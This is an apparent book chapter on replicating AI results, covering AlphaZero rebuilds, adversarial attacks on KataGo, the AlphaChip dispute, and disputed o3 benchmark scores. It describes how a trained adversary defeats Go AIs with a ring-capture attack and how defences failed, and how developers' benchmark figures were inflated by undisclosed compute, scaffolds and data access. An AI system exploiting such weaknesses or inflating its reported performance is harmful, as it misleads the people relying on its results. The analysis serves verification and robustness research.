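The ELF figure counts only the part of the run up to the point from which Facebook took its final network. The rows for AlphaZero and ELF leave out the few chips that trained the networks. TPU-years and GPU-years are not directly comparable. Tian and colleagues found that one of their GPUs generated games at roughly half the speed of one of AlphaGo Zero's TPUs. ELF and KataGo are easier to compare because both used the same model of GPU, and KataGo needed about a fiftieth as many GPU-years.

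KataGo kept AlphaZero's loop but changed many details, including how long the program searched for each move during training. Each game gives the network only one result to learn from, so it helps to play many quick games, but learning good move probabilities takes long searches. KataGo made a full search on a quarter of its moves and a brief one on the rest, and it trained only on the moves with full searches. Wu also had the network predict which player would own each point of the board at the end. Comparing these predictions with the final board shows which areas the network misjudged, which the result alone does not.

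Wu measured how much six such changes helped by removing them one at a time in shorter runs. Together they account for a ninefold reduction in computation. Wu suspects that the changes help more in longer runs and that engineering differences explain some of the remaining gap with Facebook's run, but lacked the hardware to repeat that run and check.

KataGo then played three matches of 400 games against ELF's final network. It won 239, 246 and 254 games, which correspond to leads of 69, 81 and 96 Elo points, each give or take about 36. These matches avoid much of the trouble over hardware and thinking time that followed AlphaZero's match with Stockfish. Both programs ran on the same single GPU, searching the same number of positions in the first match and taking about the same time per move in the other two. For the last match, Wu changed a setting to make ELF faster. The matches were possible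 because Facebook had published ELF's engine and weights, and a reader who distrusts Wu's settings can replay them with different ones.

### Whether a rebuild confirms more than shared code

Tanksley and Wunsch argue that an independent rebuild is worth more than a check with the developer's own code, because it "leaves no question of the efficacy of the original contribution". They are mostly right as far as the method goes. Anyone who re-ran DeepMind's code would also repeat its mistakes. If some human chess knowledge had slipped into the code unnoticed, a re-run would have produced the same strong program, and people would have gone on believing that it had learned from the rules alone. The volunteers didn't have DeepMind's code, so they couldn't have copied such a mistake from it. Their success on a mixture of home computers also shows that the method doesn't depend on Google's chips.

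The rebuilds are weaker evidence for the published method than they seem, because rebuilders don't stop at the first failure. The volunteers filled gaps in the papers with their own guesses, fixed bugs and kept changing the program until it played well. According to Wu, bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's training. The rebuilds show that something close to the published method works when skilled people correct it along the way.

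The rebuilds were not fully independent of one another either. Leela Chess Zero grew out of Leela Zero's code, and Leela Zero trained partly on games that ELF's networks had played. The three programs' success is still good evidence, but weaker than three separate confirmations would be.

"Efficacy" covers only part of what DeepMind claimed. AlphaZero's critics had mostly disputed its match results, such as the 57% score against Stockfish 8, and only re-running the matches with the original weights could test those. Tanksley and Wunsch say that having the code and weights would have cut the cost of replicating the results by several orders of magnitude.

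### What open weights made possible

Because KataGo's weights were public, outsiders could not only repeat its matches but also train an opponent solely to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

Their attacking program, the adversary, could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not inspect the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access, even if the program is commercial. The researchers also used the older versions of KataGo that Wu's project had published. Older versions of a closed system would not normally be available.

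The adversary started from random play and trained much like AlphaZero, with two differences. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an adversary that always loses learns slowly, the researchers first matched it with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

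The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules that computer Go programs use. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass early, and it won all 1,000 of its games against the first adversary. The researchers therefore trained a second one.

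The second adversary's method has more to do with Go itself. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, a setting that Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More thinking time helped KataGo only partly. It still lost 72% of 50 games, give or take 12 percentage points, when it examined ten million positions a move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

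The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, yet its 97.3% score against KataGo implies an Elo lead of more than 600 points over a program far stronger than any professional. No set of Elo ratings can fit all of these results. The 83% bound for ELF also might not hold against someone who knows a weakness, since it describes games against professionals who were playing normal Go.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those figures are low, but the adversary still chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. People were more successful at adapting. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine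 even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt in the same way. FineArt is a closed, commercial program, so an attack found by studying an open system also worked on one the researchers couldn't study.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw in that time.

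### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different version of the same attack.

The following year, several of the same researchers tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). They began with later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. A new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly. KataGo's developer added examples of this to the training as well. Another adversary, which used a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the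 May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could defend against every earlier adversary, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. The new adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, so the defence had some effect.

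The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a long ring. The researchers trained a Go program to professional level with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat that program too.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that trains only against itself may never learn what happens when an opponent plays in a way it wouldn't. If they are right, the weakness comes from the part of AlphaZero's method that all the rebuilds copied, and AlphaZero's own Go player probably had the same weakness.

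Some direct evidence for this comes from inside DeepMind. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar attack and tried it on a private replica of AlphaZero that played Go. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched 800 positions a move. They estimate that with that much search the replica was at least as strong as a top-200 professional. So AlphaZero's method produces the same kind of weakness when DeepMind implements it, at least in Go.

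But Leela was also a copy, and outsiders can't run such a test on the AlphaZero program that played Stockfish. Leela's results make DeepMind's account of that match easy to believe, because Leela learned in nearly the same way and drew level with a newer Stockfish in public. They don't show what AlphaZero itself would have scored, since Leela had a different network, hardware and openings. The evidence for the 57% score is still DeepMind's own record of the match.

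## AlphaChip and the dispute over its replication

AlphaChip is Google's system for laying out computer chips. The teams that rebuilt AlphaZero produced strong programs, but the outsiders who tried to replicate AlphaChip got worse results than Google had reported. Google replied that these outsiders had not tested the same method. The two sides have argued since 2023, partly over chip designs that only Google can see.

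### The task and the 2021 claim

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. A block can contain millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates, and a few hundred macros, which are much larger components, mainly memory. A file called the netlist records the components and their connections. In macro placement, the designer chooses positions for the macros so that the standard cells fit around them and the wires stay short. Human designers may spend months on this, because commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate each layout.

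Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a paper in *Nature*, used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Before the network starts, a separate program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters. The network then puts the macros on a grid one at a time, largest first. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the clusters by treating the wires as springs. Only then does the network receive its reward,

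R = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ are weights. The quantity in brackets is the proxy cost, a quick substitute for the power and timing figures that matter in a real chip. The network needs tens of thousands of scored examples, which the commercial software is far too slow to provide.

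Google pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its TPU chips, then ran it for up to six hours on each new block. Google claimed in its paper that the resulting layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

The main evidence was a table of results for five other TPU blocks. On all five, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in the system's layouts than in those by Google's engineers, but the total delay across all late signals was larger on three. The system's layouts used less wire on three blocks, with differences ranging from 6% less to 0.3% more. Mirhoseini and colleagues also reported better results than RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing. Annealing is a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.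 On average, the annealing layouts had 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than the system's, as estimated by the proxy measures.

### What Google released

All of these comparisons used private designs. Google kept the details of the TPU blocks confidential, along with some settings of the commercial software. The paper includes results for one public design, a processor called Ariane with 133 macros, but it uses them to compare the network with and without pre-training and to check the effect of random variation. It doesn't compare the system with human designers or rival programs on Ariane.

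The paper offered the code on request, and Google published it in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. The part that calculated the proxy cost and the part that placed the standard cells came only as binaries, compiled programs that people can run but not read. The release did not include the annealing program, the TPU blocks or the pre-trained weights.

An outsider with only the public files could run the method but could not repeat any comparison in the *Nature* paper's main table. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) nevertheless describes the system as "fully open-source" and adds that another team at Google replicated the *Nature* results before the release.

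### The 2023 replication

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what the two binaries did, then wrote their own versions of them and an annealing program. Their paper, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, lists places where Google's code and paper differed. For example, Google's paper gave congestion and density weights of 0.01 each in the reward, while the code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density. Google engineers advised the team to use 0.5 for both. The code also took as input a netlist in which other software had already roughly placed every component, which Google's paper had not mentioned.

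The team tested three public designs with 133 to 324 macros: Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool. It prepared each design for two manufacturing processes, an open one at 45 nanometres and a newer, commercial one at 12. The competing layouts came from annealing, RePlAce, Nvidia's AutoDMP, a commercial program from Cadence, and human experts at IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego. Commercial software then completed and measured every layout.

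Cadence's program needed 14% to 41% less wire than Google's method in all six tests. The human experts and the annealing program each used less wire than Google's method in five of the six. Annealing also reached a lower proxy cost in four, even though Google's network is trained specifically to reduce that cost. Google's method did better on timing, with a smaller total delay than annealing in four tests. Annealing had the lower proxy cost on all 17 of the older academic circuits tested.

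### Markov's criticism

In *The False Dawn* (2023), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined the San Diego study with an unpublished paper by a second group at Google and concluded that Google's method lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. A later version adds that no reinforcement learning method reached the top five in an open research contest in 2023.

Several objections to the *Nature* paper don't depend on any replication. Markov (2024) points out in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the six hours exclude pre-training. Spread over the five test blocks, the 48 hours of pre-training would add nearly ten hours to each, though the added time per block falls as the network places more of them. Markov also argues that five blocks are too few for measurements as noisy as timing, and that the reward includes no timing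 calculation, so better timing could be luck. The *Nature* paper doesn't report how skilled the human designers were. Mirhoseini and colleagues also gave RePlAce clustered standard cells, although its designers meant it to work on unclustered ones. Google can reply that the team had tried clustering and found that it improved RePlAce's results.

The unpublished Google paper adds little to the case. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote the paper but didn't disclose this in his critique, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. A Google committee refused to publish the paper after concluding that its experiments did not support its claims. Those experiments apparently used an internal version of the code, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

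Markov also repeats allegations of fraud from a lawsuit by a former Google employee. Goldie and colleagues deny them and quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee admitted having no evidence of fraud.

### Two readings of a failed replication

Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego team never ran the method described in the *Nature* paper. The team did no pre-training. It used 26 computing processes to generate practice layouts instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. It stopped training before the network had finished learning, and it tested on old manufacturing processes, while Google's blocks were designed for processes below 7 nanometres.

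The 2023 results have two possible explanations. Google's claim may have been wrong, or at least not true for other circuits, or the San Diego team's test may have been too different from Google's to count. The team used no pre-training and a twentieth of the practice processes, which would have made the result more impressive if it had matched the human experts. Because it did not, each difference could also explain the failure.

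Google's partial release caused some of the differences. Cheng and colleagues said they left out pre-training because the code came without scripts for it. Goldie and colleagues answered that pre-training only means running the program on several designs, which the code had always allowed. Even so, outsiders had neither Google's pre-trained weights nor its 20 blocks, so any pre-training they did would have differed from Google's.

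The critics had not released everything either. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed netlists behind the 45-nanometre results and never received them. The 12-nanometre versions were proprietary. Neither side could therefore repeat the other's main tests.

### *Nature*'s investigation and the 2025 retest

*Nature* added a note to the paper on September 20, 2023, warning readers that its performance claims were in question, and began a second round of peer review. In September 2024 it removed the note and published an addendum by Google's researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's letter saying that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The researcher who had introduced the paper in a *Nature* commentary took a different view and retracted the commentary. According to Markov, the addendum's new results came from one more private TPU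 block, so outsiders could not reproduce them.

Google also released the weights of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release and gave the system its current name. With the weights, outsiders could test Google's main explanation for the 2023 failure.

The San Diego team did so in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a peer-reviewed paper that an engineering journal accepted in December 2025. Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip both from Google's pre-trained weights and from scratch. They used 256 practice processes, doubled the maximum training length and added 7-nanometre circuits, including Google's public version of Ariane. They also improved their annealing program. The table gives the wire length in six of the tests, with pre-trained AlphaChip set to 100. Lower numbers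 are better.

| Circuit | AlphaChip, pre-trained | AlphaChip, from scratch | Annealing | Cadence | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 12 nm | 100 | 102 | 89 | 84 | 104 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 100 | 119 | 87 | 66 | 71 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 100 | 111 | 102 | 86 | 93 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 100 | 128 | 82 | 69 | 73 |
| Google's Ariane, 7 nm | 100 | 102 | 86 | 79 | 99 |
| Four joined copies of Google's Ariane, 7 nm | 100 | Training failed | 88 | 78 | 98 |

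The last two rows use an estimate of wire length made before the final wiring. Cadence's program won all six tests, and annealing beat AlphaChip in five. AlphaChip was close to the human experts on the Ariane circuits and well behind them on BlackParrot. The first four rows also have timing results. The pre-trained version had a smaller total delay than annealing in only one of them, BlackParrot at 12 nanometres. AlphaChip also took much longer to run. On the largest circuit, it needed 189 hours with 8 GPUs and 576 processor threads, while annealing took 10 hours with 80 threads and no GPU.

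Some of the San Diego researchers created RePlAce, one of the programs Google said it had beaten, so they are not neutral. Other groups have reproduced their annealing results, but their AlphaChip results come only from their own runs. As of November 2025, the San Diego researchers knew of no published reproduction of Google's claims by anyone outside the company.

### What the retest settles

The retest ran Google's pre-trained network on the same circuits as its rivals to find out whether a lack of pre-training explained the 2023 failure. Pre-training did matter, as Goldie and colleagues had argued. It reduced AlphaChip's wire length on BlackParrot by 16% at 12 nanometres and by 22% at 7, but AlphaChip still lost there to annealing, Cadence and the human experts. Markov objects that Google hasn't said which designs the network was pre-trained on, so they could include the test circuits.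 That overlap would have helped AlphaChip, so it can't explain the losses.

A shortage of computing power is now an unlikely explanation for gaps of this size. A run with all 512 practice processes and 16 GPUs would settle the dispute, but the retest used half of each. Cheng and colleagues nonetheless list this objection as fully answered. They found that using more than 256 processes saved little time, and they cite a 2022 paper in which Google researchers attributed the good results of an eight-GPU setup to its batch size, which the retest matched. The retest also trained for far longer than six hours.

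Goldie and colleagues had based their complaint about early stopping on the training curves for four of the 2023 tests. In two of them, the network was still improving when the San Diego team stopped training. In the other two, its error had jumped partway through. The retest used longer runs. On Google's own Ariane, the team trained AlphaChip from scratch to a proxy cost of 0.772, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's repository. This is the best evidence that the team was running the program properly. Training was still unreliable, though. Of two runs with identical settings on the same machine, one could succeed and the other fail.

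AlphaChip also lost to annealing and Cadence in tests on modern circuits. These tests were needed because Google had reasonably objected to the use of old technology. Wiring becomes congested at lower densities in modern processes, so the weights in the reward may need adjusting for older ones. BlackParrot's 7-nanometre version uses an academic design kit, but Google's Ariane was made for a commercial process from the chip manufacturer TSMC, so Google's objection doesn't apply to the last two rows of the table.

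One of the critics' findings did not hold up in later tests. In 2023 they reported that the rough starting positions in the netlist shortened AlphaChip's wires by 7% to 10% on one circuit, which suggested that commercial software was partly responsible for AlphaChip's results. Goldie and colleagues removed the positions for a TPU block and found that the results were no worse. When the San Diego team repeated its experiment on a 7-nanometre circuit with longer training, the starting positions gave no benefit there either.

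Goldie and colleagues also called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with a later commercial program that might have copied its ideas. The San Diego team therefore used the 7-nanometre Ariane to test two versions of Cadence's program that predated the *Nature* paper. The older versions' layouts needed less than 5% more wire than the newer version's. In a blind internal study in May 2020, however, Google's engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to those of one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, and to those of another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Goldie and colleagues say that software licences forbid a public comparison. Both results could be true, since they come from different circuits. Deciding between them would require a comparison on the same circuits and permission to publish it.

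Markov's doubt about timing has some support. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of one circuit, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.40 between the proxy cost and the final wire length, but only 0.05 and 0.09 for the two timing measures. In a sample of that size, chance alone would typically produce correlations within about 0.13 of zero, so the wire result is probably real and the timing results are indistinguishable from zero. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar calculation in 2023 because it covered only layouts with a low proxy cost. Restricting the range does weaken a correlation, but a designer choosing between good layouts needs a measure that works in that range. Repeated runs on the TPU blocks would show whether the timing gains in the *Nature* paper were due to chance.

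Google also cites its use of AlphaChip in real products. It used 10, 15 and 25 of the system's layouts in three successive TPU generations. Goldie and colleagues reasonably say that Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar chip project to defend a research paper. The layouts must therefore be good enough to manufacture. But using them doesn't show that annealing or Cadence's program would have done worse on the same blocks.

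No one outside Google has checked the original comparison on the five TPU blocks. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks than on public processors because it was trained on them. If so, the *Nature* results and the retest could both be correct. The most direct test would be to run the San Diego annealing program on the original five blocks and measure the layouts with the same commercial software. Google could do this itself, or let an outside team do it under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the scores without revealing the designs.

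## OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath score

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. Epoch AI created it with the help of more than 60 mathematicians and introduced it in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's web page for the original version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a program can check it. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems unpublished so that models would not have seen them in training.

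### The December 2024 announcement

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's chart showed o3 scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said on the company's livestream that every model then available scored under 2%. With o3, he said, "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%".

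Chen indicated in his remark that o3 had used a lot of computation, but he did not specify how much, how many attempts o3 had made at each problem, or what software it had run with. The public could not use o3 until April 16, 2025.

Epoch AI published its own test of the released model two days later and found a score of about 10%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. By the formula for benchmarks given earlier, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points for a score of 25.2% on the 180 problems that OpenAI apparently used, and about 1.8 points for a score of 10% on Epoch AI's 290. The gap of 15 points is about four times its own standard error.

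The news site BusinessGhana pointed out that OpenAI's chart had also contained a lower score for o3, which matched Epoch AI's result. So OpenAI had published a realistic figure for ordinary use, but Chen quoted the higher one and the press repeated it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI didn't know what the higher scores meant.

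The gap for o3-mini was even wider. OpenAI's higher figure was 32%, while Epoch AI measured 11% with the model at its highest reasoning effort. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher performance from the model.

Even a score published with its full test conditions would have been hard to interpret, because outsiders couldn't see the problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay about o3-mini's score, notes that the model solved 28% of the problems in the hardest tier, almost the same share as it solved overall. The essay suggests that a similar share of problems in every tier happened to need few new ideas. If a later model scored 60%, readers would not know whether it was much better at mathematics or had only solved the remaining easy problems.

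### Possible causes of the gap

Epoch AI suggested that its result might have been lower because OpenAI used a better scaffold, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only guess. Another possible cause, and the best documented, is a change in the model itself.

OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model from the one it showed in December. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said on a livestream that the released version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, so its benchmark results might differ. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 15 points are due to the change of version. The same month, Meta admitted that it had promoted scores from a version of a model that developers could not get.

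Chen mentioned the extra computation but not how much was used. Epoch AI's own settings may also have widened the gap. In November 2025, it raised its limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. The limit was therefore probably about 100,000 tokens when Epoch AI tested o3, which might have solved more problems with a higher one.

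The scaffold is undocumented. Glazer mentioned tool use and majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. Epoch AI's test already let models write and run Python code, so that tool alone can't explain the difference. A scaffold can have a very large effect, though. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps, according to Buntz (2026) in the trade publication *Research & Development World*.

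Epoch AI believed that OpenAI had used a November 2024 set of 180 problems, while its own test used 290 problems from a set dated February 2025. The newer problems may have been harder for o3, but they can hardly explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the older set means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch AI kept all the old problems except the ten it later made public, at least 35 of those 45 would still be in the newer set. If o3 solved those again, it would score at least 12% even if it failed every new problem, which is unlikely.

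The reported score of 25.2% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 180, since 45 would be 25.0% and 46 would be 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or scored a different number of problems.

The two scores in OpenAI's chart are the best clue to the main cause. They presumably came from the same model and the same problems, yet they differ by about as much as OpenAI's headline figure differs from Epoch AI's. If so, some mixture of computation, repeated attempts and scaffolding was enough to produce a gap of this size, though only OpenAI could say which of them mattered most.

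### The preview and released versions on ARC-AGI

A second benchmark gives a clearer comparison between the two versions of o3 because the same outside group tested both. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, whose puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test the December model, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives those results, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) covers the released model. The scores below are for the 100 private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

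| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | High reasoning effort | Too few answers to score |

At medium effort, the released model returned no answer to seven of the puzzles, and ARC Prize marked those wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below the lower of the preview's two scores.

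At high effort, the released model answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, or about 30. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard. The answers that came back first were more often correct, and the missing puzzles tended to be ones the model also failed at weaker settings. Its score on all 100 puzzles could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on the 63 it didn't answer. A developer who published only the 82% could have made the released model look about as strong as the preview.

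The two versions differed in several ways, so the difference in their ARC-AGI scores can't be attributed to one cause either. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model was tuned for chat and other products, could process images, and did not offer as much test-time compute as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public practice puzzles, which is the milder form of contamination described earlier. It had not directly trained the released model on them. When ARC Prize published the December results, it had not tested a preview without this training, so it couldn't estimate how much the training had helped.

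Unlike OpenAI in its FrontierMath claim, ARC Prize reported how much computation the preview used. With six samples per puzzle, the model used 335,000 tokens on each, at an estimated cost of $26. With 1,024 samples, it used 57 million tokens, at $4,560 a puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5. Using 172 times as much computation raised the score by 12 points. These figures let readers see that the 87.5% score came from a setting that almost no customer would pay for. ARC Prize also released the prompt and the model's attempts on public puzzles.

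### Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see it

The dispute over the score overlapped with a separate one about whether FrontierMath was independent of OpenAI. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned, and owned, the 300 problems that formed the core of the benchmark. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore did not have the same access to the problems and solutions.

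None of this was public when Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath. Its contract barred it from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch AI says it asked for permission before the November launch and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. On the day of that announcement, it added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". The line did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions. Epoch AI explained both facts a month later, after one of its contractors complained on the discussion site LessWrong that the mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's involvement.

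The contract explains Epoch AI's public silence better than it explains why many of the mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI said the agreement allowed it to tell them this. It said its communication should have been "more systematic and transparent". Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, accepted that it should also have pushed harder for permission to be open about the partnership from the start. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part.

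OpenAI's access matters because a developer with the answers can inflate its score by training on them. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to do this, but the agreement was only verbal, and outsiders could not check it. A developer can also benefit by testing many candidate models on the problems and keeping whichever does best. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

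In *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025), the AI critic Gary Marcus called on OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered *Fortune*'s question about this when the article appeared. Glazer believed OpenAI's report was accurate but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

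The low score in OpenAI's chart is some evidence against the worst suspicion, that o3 had memorised the answers. A model that had memorised them should have scored high without using much computation. This argument doesn't rule out subtler benefits, such as choosing the version of o3 that happened to do well on these problems. Epoch AI's 10% doesn't settle the question either, since it came from a different version of o3 and from a test that included problems OpenAI had.

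### What the held-out problems can show

Besiroglu described the reserved problems in January 2025 as an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set" that allowed independent checks. But Epoch AI said in its formal statement that the set was unfinished and that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without their solutions. The set was therefore only partly held out, since a developer with the questions could still pay mathematicians to solve them, though this would take much more effort than reading the answers.

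By 2026 Epoch AI was publishing exact figures for OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the solutions to 237 of them. Tier 4, a research-level set added in 2025, had 48 private problems. OpenAI had 28 of these with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 and their solutions.

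Epoch AI can therefore compare a model's scores on the two groups. If OpenAI's access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, the model should have done worse on the reserved problems. It did in Tiers 1 to 3, solving 42% of the reserved problems and 52% of the others. In Tier 4 it did better on the reserved problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them reserved.

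These results make a large advantage for OpenAI unlikely, at least on Tier 4, but they don't rule out a moderate one. With only 53 reserved solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, a gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The results also concern models released well after o3-preview, so they are only indirect evidence about the 25.2% score.

Released models did reach that level within a year. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports a best single-run score of 29% by October 2025. OpenAI's December figure was a fair indication of how well later models would score, but a poor guide to the o3 that customers got in April.

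### FrontierMath in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, the proportion rose to 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, then released the remaining 338 as a second version in June. Outsiders could not have found these errors because all but 12 of the problems were secret. Both of o3's scores came from the faulty version. Models generally score higher on the corrected one, so both scores probably understate what o3 could do.

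Epoch AI's current page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, discloses much more about the test conditions than OpenAI's 2024 announcement did. It includes the full prompt and lists the Python libraries a model may use. A model has a million tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes, and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Readers can view complete logs for the public problems. The page also states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

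The best models now solve nearly all of the test's problems. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for the model of that name, or 40 of the 41 private problems. A note below the results explains that each score is the highest at any level of effort, and that OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its public interface. This is more detail than Chen gave listeners in 2024, though the announcement still leads with the best-case scores. Its opening also advertises the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 but leaves the special software to a footnote.

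Epoch AI has meanwhile turned to problems that nobody has solved. Its *AI in math* lists a collection of these from January 2026 and a second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, from September. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes the benchmark as a set of 68 significant questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proofs. Nobody can give a sponsor the solutions in advance because they don't exist yet, and the fixed budget prevents a developer from raising its score by using an undisclosed amount of computation.

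## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena ranking

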